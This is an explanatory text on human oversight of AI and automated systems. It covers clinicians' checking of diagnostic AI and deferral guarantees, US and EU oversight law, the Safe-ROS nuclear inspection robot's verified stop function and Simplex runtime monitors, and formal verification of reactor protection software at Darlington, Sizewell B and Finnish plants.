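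Promising to retrain staff after a failure is not enough, because training takes time to work. If new training takes effect only in the fourth period and staff lose 10% of their skill each period, they must start with $1/0.9^3 = 1.37$ times the skill they need. Airlines require practice in advance, and a US airline pilot may not fly without having made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days. A hospital could schedule sessions without AI and measure detection in them. Gan and Gan's figures are illustrative, and they acknowledge that no existing study isolates the effect of lost practice on later detection.

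### Cases the AI passes to a clinician

A deferral system answers the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to clinicians, so they don't have to check everything. Its developers can offer a statistical guarantee for the cases it answers by setting a confidence threshold, applying it to labelled cases not used in training, and counting the errors. If the system answers 300 cases without an error, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would get 300 in a row right less than 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$).

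The guarantee holds only if future patients resemble the labelled ones, and if the developers chose the threshold beforehand or corrected for trying several. It also applies only to the average error rate, so the rate may be higher for some groups of patients.

Patients depend on the error rate of the whole arrangement. If the system defers a share $q$ of cases, that rate is

$$(1-q)\,e_M + q\,e_H$$

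where $e_M$ is the system's error rate on the cases it answers and $e_H$ is the clinician's on the cases it defers. Suppose the system answers 80% of cases with 1% errors, and clinicians get 10% of the rest wrong. The overall rate is 0.8% + 2% = 2.8%. If the clinicians' error rate doubles to 20%, the overall rate becomes 4.8%, although the guarantee for the system is as valid as before.

Developers usually estimate $e_H$ from past decisions and assume that it stays the same. CoDoC, which researchers at Google published in 2023, learns from past cases whether to rely on the AI or the clinician. On British breast-screening records, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, but the clinicians behind those records had worked without it. Clinicians using such a system would see mostly difficult cases and know that the AI was unsure about each one. They might become more careful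 or tire, and they would get less practice on ordinary cases.

Measuring the clinicians' error rate only on deferred cases would account for the difficulty of those cases, but not for these changes in behaviour. A more robust approach is to calculate the highest clinician error rate that would still meet the safety target. In the example, keeping overall errors below 3% requires $e_H$ to stay below 11%. The hospital can then regularly audit a sample of deferred cases and stop relying on the guarantee if the rate exceeds that limit.

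### What the law assumes about checking

US law treats a clinician's ability to check software as a reason to regulate it less. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so is exempt from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria. One is that the professional can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images fails another criterion, so the X-ray model in Jabbour's trial would count as a device, while a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests diagnoses might not.

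In its 2022 guidance, the FDA advised developers to describe the software's logic, data and testing in plain language. It also treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, partly because of automation bias. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this position for cases where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The sepsis trial offers some support for the change, since a single recommendation did no worse than a list.

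The European Union relies on human oversight differently, by requiring it for systems that it does regulate. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

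These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The 2024 Act put medical devices that need outside assessment in the second group.

Critics argue that such rules assume a kind of checking that studies have not found. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. The medical trials support this view. Article 14 asks for awareness of automation bias, but that awareness did not protect the trained doctors in Pakistan. The CORA study raises a harder problem for the FDA's criterion. Its physicians reviewed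 the basis of each recommendation, citation by citation, but when the citations seemed to support a wrong answer, most of those who had been right changed their minds.

Defenders of the rules can reply that the same study shows the value of review. Physicians who found no support in the citations nearly always kept their correct answer, and they could not have looked for support if CORA had given only a verdict. The sepsis trial shows that doctors can follow poor advice but can also improve on it. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their developers to manage risks, so it does not rely on oversight alone.

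This reply works better for Europe than for the United States, where software that meets the criteria avoids FDA review and the clinician may be the main safeguard left. In both places, the rules would be more convincing if developers had to test realistic users with planted errors and show what share of the mistakes clinicians catch. Gan and Gan also point out that Articles 14 and 26 of the European rules do not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without it.

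## A nuclear inspection robot with a verified stop function

Clinicians who check AI advice have to catch each error when it appears, but engineers building a robot can give that job to a small program simple enough to verify and leave a person to deal with what happens afterwards. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did this at the University of Manchester for a wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear store, where radiation, contamination and weak structures put human inspectors at risk. Britain plans to decommission 17 old nuclear sites, and one of them, Sellafield, accounts for about 85% of the country's nuclear waste.

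### Two controllers on one robot

The robot is a Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled vehicle with a lidar. It uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), software through which the parts of a robot exchange messages. Standard ROS packages estimate the robot's position from lidar readings, plan a path to the next inspection point and send velocity commands to the wheels. Nobody has verified these packages, and some rely on probabilistic estimates that can produce unsafe movements when the sensor data are noisy.

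A separate safety system watches for obstacles. It consists of an agent, a program that follows explicit rules and stores facts about the world, called beliefs. Its only rule is that when it acquires the belief "too close", it sends the stop command and then adds the belief "stopped".

A Java program gives the agent the belief "too close" when the smallest distance in the laser scan falls below 5 cm. The agent's stop command goes to an interceptor, a short Python program between the navigation software and the wheels. The interceptor normally passes velocity commands on unchanged, but after a stop command it replaces them with zero velocity.

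### From a sentence to a formula

An earlier hazard analysis had produced the requirement that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles. Benjumea and colleagues narrowed this down: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. They then entered the requirement into FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), which accepts English sentences with fixed slots for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. Their sentence says that whenever "too close" is true, the agent shall eventually satisfy "stopped". FRET translates it into temporal logic:

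$$\Box(\text{too close} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{stopped})$$

The box again means "at every moment", and the diamond means "now or at some later moment".

In the translation, "immediately" became "eventually" because the model checker the team used next cannot handle explicit time, although FRET can express deadlines. A robot that stopped ten minutes after detecting a wall would satisfy the formula. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking the timing separately, as other researchers have done for the software of self-driving vehicles travelling in convoy.

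### What the proofs cover

The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder, checks the agent's actual program instead of an abstract model of it. It confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, the agent eventually believes it has stopped.

The agent adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the stop command, without measuring whether the wheels are still turning. The proof therefore shows that the agent finishes executing its rule, but not that the robot stops.

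A formula of the form "if A, then B" also holds if A never happens. During model checking, a small test program stands in for the sensors and supplies the agent's beliefs. The extract in the paper supplies "stopped" at random but not "too close". If nothing else in the test program supplies "too close", the agent never faces an obstacle and the formula holds trivially. The code is public, so anyone can check this. The wrongly declared variable in the cockpit assistant's model caused a similar problem.

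The team verified the interceptor with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that uses the solver Z3. They wrote a model of the interceptor in Dafny, and the verifier proved two properties automatically:

- if the agent has requested a stop, the output is zero velocity;
- otherwise, the output is the velocity command that came in.

These results apply to the model, and no proof connects it to the Python program that the robot runs. In the model, the interceptor produces output only when a new velocity command arrives. If the navigation software sends ten commands a second, a robot that worked this way could keep its old speed for up to a tenth of a second after the stop command. If the navigation software crashed, the interceptor would never send zero velocity.

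### Tests in simulation and in the laboratory

The team tested the robot in a simulated nuclear store, where it had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. The navigation software steered the robot too close to walls and objects so often that the team had to adjust its settings, and the agent still had to stop the robot several times. In the laboratory, the robot drove among cones and barrels. The team moved some of them from their mapped positions beforehand and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

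The tests show that the parts work together, which neither proof covers. However, the paper doesn't report how many runs there were, how fast the robot was going or how much space was left when it stopped.

Other robotics projects give mixed evidence on how far to trust simulation. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a British white paper on robots in hazardous environments, cites a study in which a crude simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from an international workshop, describes software for a robotic arm that catches space debris. Physical tests of that software revealed hardware limits that simulation had not.

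### What remains unproved

Benjumea and colleagues state that their guarantees apply mainly to the agent's internal decisions. The other steps between an obstacle appearing and the robot stopping depend on assumptions.

| Part of the chain | What the proofs take for granted |
|---|---|
| Laser sensor | The obstacle appears in the scan at its true distance. |
| Message delivery | The stop command gets from the agent to the interceptor, and in time. |
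| Independence | A fault in the shared lidar, computer or ROS software does not disable the navigation and the safety system together. |
| Braking | A zero-velocity command stops the robot in the space available. |
| The 5 cm threshold | 5 cm is enough, although the paper does not derive it from speed or braking. |
| After the stop | The place where the robot stops is safe. |

The laser assumption could fail in ordinary conditions. The software flattens the lidar's three-dimensional data into a two-dimensional scan, so a low or overhanging object may be missing from the scan. The lidar also measures distance from itself, not from the robot's edge. If it sits 20 cm behind the front edge and no software corrects for this, the robot will hit an obstacle ahead before the reading falls to 5 cm.

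The team eventually wants to run the safety system on its own computer with its own sensors. This would remove the shared faults but not the other assumptions.

### A correct stop command that comes too late

Suppose the robot is travelling at speed $v$, that $\tau$ seconds pass between the obstacle crossing the threshold and the brakes taking effect, and that the robot then slows at a constant rate $b$. Its stopping distance is

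$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

This is the safe following distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines for cars, applied to a robot that does not speed up and a stationary obstacle. Assume that $\tau$ is 0.2 seconds, half for waiting for the next laser scan and half for software, messages and motors, and that $b$ is 1 metre per second squared.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
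|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 2 cm | 0.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 0.2 m/s | 4 cm | 2 cm | 6 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 10 cm | 12.5 cm | 22.5 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 20 cm | 50 cm | 70 cm |

With these figures, a 5 cm threshold is enough only at speeds below about 0.17 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second and hits the obstacle before the brakes take effect. The formula still holds, because the agent has sent the right command and recorded that it has stopped.

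A better requirement would make the threshold depend on speed and set a deadline for the stop. A proof could then cover the closed loop, using measured limits on the delay and the braking. Such a threshold could keep the robot out of narrow aisles, because the Java program uses the smallest distance in the whole scan. For example, a robot 60 cm wide that needed 22.5 cm of clearance on every side could not drive along an aisle narrower than 105 cm. Checking only the direction of travel would avoid this, but the agent would then need a more complicated rule.

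### The Simplex architecture

Safe-ROS belongs to a family of designs that began with the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), Simplex pairs a high-performing but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A runtime monitor switches control to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe state. The main controller can be a neural network far too large to verify, because the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it. Reactor protection systems are similarly separate from the systems that run the plant.

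The guarantee depends on a set of recoverable states, from which the backup can still keep the system safe. The system must start in this set, and the backup must always have an action that keeps it there. The monitor must let the main controller act only if its action would also keep the system in the set. If these conditions hold, the system never leaves the set, whatever the main controller does.

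For the inspection robot, a state is recoverable if the distance to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance $d$. At 0.5 metres per second, $d$ is 22.5 cm, but the agent sends its command only when the obstacle is 5 cm away. The program of a runtime monitor with this threshold is verified to be correct, but the monitor does not meet the conditions for the Simplex guarantee.

### Extending Simplex to obstacle detection

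A monitor also has to detect the danger. Bansal and several colleagues had earlier developed Perception Simplex, which backs up a car's neural network with a conventional program that looks for clusters of laser points. They worked out when this program is certain to detect an obstacle. At distance $x$, the obstacle's height $y$ must satisfy

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the sensor and the program. As an invented example, let $k$ be 0.02 and $b$ be 0.1 metres. The program is then certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall once it is within 20 metres. A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 46 km/h, so that is its highest safe speed for such obstacles.

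This approach avoids defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels, because the program only has to establish that something tall enough is there. However, the program cannot tell whether the object is in the car's path, and its only response is a full stop, so the car brakes for objects it would have passed safely.

Synergistic Simplex, the 2026 version, adds two links between the neural network and the safety layer (the detection program and its monitor) to reduce unnecessary stops. If the network proposes an unsafe action, one link lets the safety layer send back the constraint that the action would violate, such as the position of an obstacle, and request a new plan. If the new plan also fails the check, the car brakes. This link keeps the guarantee because the safety layer checks every plan before the car follows it.

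The other link lets the safety layer use the network's estimate of where the lanes are, so that it brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane. Safety designers normally forbid using unverified information this way. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the information comes from a function independent of the supervised one, meaning that neither feeds into the other. The guarantee covers cases in which the network misses an obstacle but everything else works, including the sensors and brakes. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

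Two functions are "independent" here if there is no path between them, which does not make them statistically independent. They can still fail together, for example in fog. In the tests, a single driving network detected both obstacles and lanes. If both detections fail, a car with the new design may ignore an obstacle that Perception Simplex would have braked for. Suppose a missed obstacle leads to an accident 50% of the time when nothing corrects it, and a lane error does so 30% of the time. Suppose also that a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. When both detections fail, the chance of an accident is then 65% with no safety layer, 30% with Perception Simplex and 47.5% with the new design. Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk and call it marginal, but its size depends on how often the two detections fail together.

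They tested the lane link in a driving simulator, running each design ten times for each of two positions of a parked obstacle. In every run, they made the network act as if the obstacle were not there.

| | Network alone | Perception Simplex | With lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
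| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 100% | 10% | 70% |

They used a different simulator to test the link that requests a new plan, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes despite an undetected obstacle in its lane. No test has yet combined both links in one system.

### What the person does after a stop

If an operator is driving the inspection robot remotely at 0.5 metres per second and a drum is 1 metre ahead, the operator has about one and a half seconds to notice the drum and press stop, given the braking figures above. A response model $H$ for this operator has to assume constant attention and quick reactions. Studies of pilots and drivers do not support that assumption.

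With a working stop function, $H$ no longer needs a reaction time. The operator instead has to find out why the robot stopped and decide whether to restart it, send it another way or retrieve it. The operator may have minutes or hours to do this before the battery runs low. The new assumption is that nobody restarts the robot before finding the cause.

Safe-ROS does not yet enforce this. Benjumea and colleagues write that normal driving resumes once the stop signals cease, so if someone moves the obstacle, the robot starts moving again without anyone's permission. If the obstacle stays, the interceptor blocks all movement, including backing away, and someone has to step in. In the Dafny model, by contrast, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, and the extracts of the agent's program in the paper contain no such message. A full specification would need to define who or what may end a stop.

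Frequent unnecessary stops could undermine the new assumption. Suppose the robot stops 50 times a month and 49 of those stops are unnecessary. An operator who restarts it every time without looking will be right 98% of the time and have little reason to start checking. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, warn that a guard that acts too often may encourage operators to ignore or disable it.

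The operator also needs information to make a diagnosis. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a robot that answers questions about its decisions, though they had not built it. If the operator asked why it went to point C and not point B, the robot would reply that its sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector could also ask why it cannot go to a certain place, to test whether it respects a safety rule. The answers come from the robot's own beliefs, so an obstacle that exists only because of a sensor fault would produce the same explanation as a real one. The paper also proposes showing the operator an image of the obstacle, which is important because the operator can check the explanation against it.

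Another Manchester design takes more control away from the operator. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical inspection robot that patrols at full speed when radiation is low and slows down when radiation passes a first limit. Above a second limit, it halts and waits for someone to recover it. The robot ignores the operator's commands in both the slowed and halted modes. Among other properties, the team used model checking to verify that the robot cannot leave the halted mode before the mission ends.

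No mistaken command from the operator can then drive the robot further into danger, so $H$ does not have to rule one out. But the robot halts where the radiation is high, which may damage its electronics, and the operator cannot drive it out. Stopping is not always the safe choice, and the workshop report describes a mine-inspection drone that instead retraces its path and lands after losing its signal. Benjumea and colleagues also want their robot to be able to return to a door, which needs a verified route as well as a verified stop.

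### Safety cases for nuclear robots in the UK

A nuclear site in Britain must justify a robot to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) with a safety case. Anderson and Dennis drafted one for a hypothetical robot boat that surveys a pond where spent fuel lies under more than 10 metres of water. They concentrated on collisions and estimated that a collision would expose a person to less than 2 millisieverts, a tenth of the UK's annual legal limit for radiation workers. The law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the case compares ways to prevent collisions.

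One option is a ring of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it trips a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The robot cannot steer away from the obstacle, but the mechanism is so simple that engineers can predict its behaviour and estimate how often it will fail. Anderson and Dennis are fairly confident that a site could use this today.

The other is rule-based software that can take evasive action. Either an image classifier or a separate collision sensor can trigger it, so it fails to respond to an obstacle only if both miss it. False alarms from either also trigger it, adding to the unnecessary manoeuvres. Model checking could verify the rules, and a timer could stop the robot if the software responded too slowly. Anderson and Dennis judged that the tools were not yet mature, because the model checker and the language for writing the rules are academic software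 that depends on Java, which is not designed for real-time safety systems.

Safe-ROS uses the same academic tools, but its agent does only what the whiskers do, and the case for its reliability is currently weaker than theirs. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could replace the agent, and they present the work as a first step towards behaviour that simple hardware cannot provide. The site's licence holder or the ONR would have to accept the tools before anyone could use them on a nuclear site.

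ONR staff helped write the 2021 white paper, according to Luckcuck and colleagues. It recommends that engineers never connect a machine-learning classifier directly to a robot's motors. A simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse, possibly running on separate hardware, should check the classifier's output first. The white paper also recommends that engineers define the robot's tasks precisely and trace each requirement through to the finished system, as the Manchester team did for the stop function.

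The white paper has separate principles for robots under human control and for autonomous robots, but developers of an autonomous robot have to consider both sets, including the duties that concern its operator. The white paper says that any harm is likely to fall mainly on workers, that developers should consult them during design, and that the data a robot collects must not be used to monitor its operators.

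Discussions with the ONR have also raised the risk to people who recover failed robots. Luckcuck and Farrell (2020), in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems*, report from two workshops that a breakdown can bring a person back into the hazardous area the robot was meant to keep them out of. An unnecessary stop therefore exposes someone to radiation if they have to retrieve the robot manually. Participants also worried that working with robots would make staff complacent.

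In September 2024 the ONR and five other British safety and regulatory bodies discussed what evidence they would want for autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants expected proof that operators can intervene effectively. But the group working on the nuclear example wanted the safety case to explain how the robot handles failures without human intervention.

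A robot can meet both demands if its safety case relies on the operator only for recovery, not for preventing collisions. The operator could still have a stop button that always works, since an extra stop seldom makes things worse. Commands to move again would need more care. A design that blocks all of them, like that of the robot that halts in high radiation, would need evidence that a person can safely go in and fetch the robot.

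## Verified protection software and operator action in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators were assessing safety-critical software and the people who work alongside it long before anyone proposed an autonomous robot for a nuclear store. They worried most about the software in the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Engineers in Canada, Britain and Finland have used formal methods on such software, while safety analysts have worked out how far a plant may depend on its operators.

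### What a protection system does

A protection system monitors the reactor and shuts it down, or "trips" it, when a measurement passes a limit. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, call it a watchdog. At Darlington, a nuclear station east of Toronto, separate computers run the reactor day to day, so the protection system only handles monitoring and shutdown.

Darlington has two shutdown systems for each reactor. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Each system has three channels with their own sensors and computers, and the reactor trips if two of the three signal a trip. The rod system repeats its calculation about 20 times a second.

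This job suits formal verification unusually well. The first system's trip computer has only 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Safety analysts have already fixed the limits as numbers, so the specification doesn't have to define vague concepts such as "a pedestrian". A trip is also the one safe action, so the specification can require one in any doubtful case. An unnecessary trip costs money, because other power stations have to make up the lost electricity, but it rarely endangers anyone.

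Protection becomes more complicated after the reactor shuts down. The fuel still produces about 7% of its full-power heat at first and more than 1% an hour later, so pumps have to keep cooling it. Starting or stopping a pump, or opening or closing a valve, at the wrong moment can do harm. Cooling can continue for days, and operators make many of the decisions during that time.

### The tables at Darlington

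Canada's regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the utility Ontario Hydro in 1982 that it did not object in principle to shutdown systems run by software. By 1987 the software had passed extensive tests, but the board could not determine from the documents whether it met its requirements. The board hired David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, who recommended restructuring the program. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the code had a good record and that rewriting it could introduce new errors.

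Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, describe the compromise of 1989, a mathematical inspection of the code as it stood:

1. One team rewrote the informal requirements as tables of mathematical conditions and results.
2. Another worked from the code and wrote a table for each routine, giving its outputs as functions of its inputs.
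3. A third compared the two sets of tables and either proved by hand that they matched or recorded the difference.
4. Ontario Hydro's safety staff judged each difference, and programmers changed the code only where safety was at stake.

The work took about 35 person-years, and the most advanced tool used was Microsoft Excel. Up to 30 people worked on it at once, and a consultant whom Ontario Hydro hired for six weeks stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders.

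People who took part disagree about what the inspection achieved. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that it found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation. Ontario Hydro and the software's developer maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem. Nancy Leveson, whom Ontario Hydro hired separately, found no error that could lead to a hazard, although her analysis led to 42 changes. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the inspection found safety-related discrepancies in an earlier version and none in the final one.

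One estimate puts the verification at about a quarter of the 16 million Canadian dollars that the shutdown computers cost. In *Parnas Tables*, Bill Kelly, a retired engineer who worked on the tables, estimates at least 18 million dollars and later "upwards of 30M$", spent "with no increase in safety". His 18 million figure seems to assume 60 people working 60-hour weeks for a year, or 187,000 hours, whereas 35 person-years is about 70,000 hours. Both estimates are less than the cost of delay, since the software held up the plant for at least two or three months and each idle month cost about 20 million dollars in interest.

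Kelly also objects that the Darlington proofs left out the software's kernel, the compiler, the timing and the computer's arithmetic. The seL4 developers list similar gaps in their own proofs, but those proofs were machine-checked and extended down to the code, while Darlington's were written by hand.

The board licensed the plant for full power in February 1990 on condition that Ontario Hydro redesign the software. The board accepted that the program was safe to run but was not convinced that anyone could change it safely.

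### Designing software for proof

For the redesign, engineers wrote the requirements as tables from the start. Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, give the table that selects the limit on neutron power. Operators can request three special limits with push buttons:

| Condition | Limit in force |
|---|---|
| Low-power limit requested | low-power |
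| Low-power cancelled, abnormal 2 requested | abnormal 2 |
| Low-power and abnormal 2 cancelled, abnormal 1 requested | abnormal 1 |
| All three cancelled | normal |

A valid table has to pass two checks. Its conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ must never overlap, and together they must cover every case:

$$c_i \land c_j \Leftrightarrow \text{false} \ \ (i \neq j), \qquad c_1 \lor \dots \lor c_n \Leftrightarrow \text{true}$$

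Three requests, each either active or cancelled, make eight combinations. The rows cover four, two, one and one of them without overlap, so each combination matches exactly one row. If the engineer had left "low-power cancelled" out of the second row, two combinations would match both of the first two rows, and the table would give two answers for each.

A second table specifies how the system interprets the buttons, including when the operator makes a mistake. If the operator presses "on" and "off" together, or if a button sticks, the system treats the limit as requested.

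The engineers then had to prove that the software matched the tables. Lawford and Wassyng give the condition as

$$\text{REQ} = \text{OUT} \circ \text{SOF} \circ \text{IN}$$

From right to left, IN describes how sensors turn physical quantities into numbers, SOF what the software does with those numbers, and OUT how its results become signals to the equipment. Together they must satisfy the requirements, REQ. For example, a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin might become 3.4 volts at the sensor, then the number 2785 in the computer, and finally 500 kelvin in the software. In the formula $E, H, S \vdash R$, IN and OUT belong to $E$, so the proof does not cover faulty sensors.

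The engineers split the software into more than 200 blocks. The PVS proof assistant checked about 70% of them, and people justified the rest by hand because those blocks involved timing or the order in which parts of the program ran. PVS could rerun its proofs overnight after any change.

Timing also caused a misunderstanding. The requirements set a tolerance for how often the software had to read each input, but set no timing tolerance for certain intermediate calculations. One group concluded that any timing was acceptable, and another that no deviation was allowed. The software designers produced a design quite different from what the verifiers expected, and Wassyng and Lawford write that each group cited the precision of the mathematics to support its own reading.

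### Sizewell B and later British reactors

Sizewell B was the first British nuclear station to rely on computers for its main protection. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* shows four separate channels, called guardlines, whose outputs are combined by voting. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the government told Parliament that inspectors would not let the software operate until the utility, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. A second protection system that did not use computers backed up the first.

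Part of the evidence came from static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work. As at Darlington, analysts did it after the code was finished. They used MALPAS, a set of tools that derives a formula for the outputs along each path through a routine, so that analysts can compare the formulas with the specification. Two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, also developed a way to show that the program in the memory chips matched the source code. Their check catches errors that the compiler introduces, which addresses one of Kelly's complaints about Darlington.

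British practice still combines a careful developer with an independent check. According to MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*, a software vendor's account, the utility EDF first asks whether the supplier followed the relevant standards. Other people then test and analyse the product, and static analysis is mandatory for the most critical software. In 2020 the engineering firm Atkins won the contract to analyse the protection software for Hinkley Point C with the MALPAS tools, which must be done before the reactors are fuelled. Atkins expected it to be the largest proof yet with those tools, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020).

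### What model checking found in Finland

Since 2008, VTT, a Finnish state research centre, has used model checking on the instrumentation and control (I&C) logic of nuclear plants. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reviews VTT's work for the regulator on Olkiluoto 3, a new reactor, and for utilities on the renewal of two older reactors at Loviisa and the early design of a planned one, Hanhikivi 1.

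The projects found 66 confirmed design issues. Some led to changes, including in Loviisa's trip system. The table lists the issues' most common features, and one issue can have several.

| Feature of the issue | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment could start or act when it should not | 22 | 33% |
| The fault needed events within milliseconds of each other | 20 | 30% |
| An operator acted wrongly or at a bad moment | 18 | 27% |
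| Several systems interacted | 8 | 12% |
| The logic froze permanently in one state | 5 | 8% |

A simplified example comes from Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*. A plant has three redundant subsystems, and staff may "inhibit" one of them, which disconnects it from the process for testing or maintenance. The logic must never let them inhibit all three:

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{inhibited}_1 \land \text{inhibited}_2 \land \text{inhibited}_3)$$

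The operator has one switch for each subsystem. The logic allows an inhibition only if a single switch is on, and it remembers each inhibition it has allowed. The model checker found this sequence:

| Step | Switches on | Number the logic counts | Subsystems inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | one | 1 |
| 2 | 2 (1 goes off at the same instant) | one | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 (2 goes off at the same instant) | one | 1, 2 and 3 |

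Only one switch is on at each step, so the logic detects no fault, but by the end no subsystem can act on the plant. The original model had 49 logic blocks and nearly a thousand trillion reachable states. A tester would be unlikely to try this sequence because the switches must change within the same processing cycle, and an operator would be almost as unlikely to produce it. But the repair is probably simple, because the logic could count inhibited subsystems instead of active switches.

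In another example, if an operator presses "acknowledge" just before an alarm condition arises, the alarm does not appear, even after the operator releases the button.

Model checking finds such cases because it treats the operator's buttons like any other input and tries every sequence of presses. The response model $H$ is therefore as weak as possible, since it lets the operator press anything at any time. Proving a property under this model requires no evidence about how operators behave. As with other crude models of people, many of the counterexamples are far-fetched. Pakonen's assessments of the issues range from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function.

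Most of this work assumes the hardware running the logic never fails, though Pakonen and colleagues later added single hardware failures with almost no extra computation. VTT has since used the method on the renewal of two more of Finland's older reactors, Olkiluoto 1 and 2. *Formal safety assessment methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP* reports that VTT found contradictory commands, frozen logic and unwanted actions in the new designs.

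### What regulators still wanted

No regulator accepted a proof as sufficient on its own. Lawford and Wassyng insist that engineers keep testing, because they verify models but test the real system. At Darlington, engineers also repeated by hand everything the proof tools had done, since a fault in an unqualified tool could have hidden an error.

Testing alone could not make the safety case, by the same arithmetic that applies to deferral systems. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 realistic random tests without a failure. Showing that it fails on fewer than 1 in a million takes about 3 million such tests.

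A second, different shutdown system makes reliability targets easier to meet. Each Darlington shutdown system may be unavailable for at most a thousandth of the time, or just under nine hours a year. If the two failed independently, both would be unavailable at once for only about 30 seconds a year. To make independence more plausible, Ontario Hydro used different computers, programming languages, teams and shutdown methods for the two systems. But both protect against the same list of accidents, so neither would help with an accident that the analysts left off the list.

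Regulators also wanted a documented development process. The international standard for this is IEC 60880, first published in 1986 as IEC 880. In 1988 an internal Ontario Hydro review found that Darlington's software compared poorly with the standard. The 2006 edition covers software for the most safety-critical functions, from requirements through design, independent verification and testing to later changes. Following the standard doesn't by itself make software correct, but it produces the documents the Canadian board needed before it could review anything.

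*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how the regulator checked the redesigned system. The regulator agreed on the process in advance, then picked one slice of the finished product and had the engineers walk through it. The developers could not predict which slice it would choose, so they had to do all the work properly.

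### The first thirty minutes

Nuclear designers rely on automatic systems for the first part of an accident and on operators only later, whereas Boeing counted on pilots to react within about four seconds. In Britain, under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), safety systems should start and work without human action for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. Inspectors apply this expectation with judgement, and a designer can argue for an exception.

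The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets criteria for when a safety analysis may rely on a manual action. It dates from 1984, and the American Nuclear Society revised it in 1994 and 2019. The 1994 edition bases the time allowed for diagnosis on the type of event and the time for carrying out the action on the number of steps.

US regulators expect more than a paper analysis showing that operators can act in time. They review control rooms using NUREG-0711, whose third revision appeared in 2012. Under this guidance, the applicant identifies the human actions that matter most to safety, designs displays, procedures and training around them, and then has crews run realistic accidents in a simulator that reproduces the whole control room. For an action that backs up digital protection, the applicant must also show that the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin.

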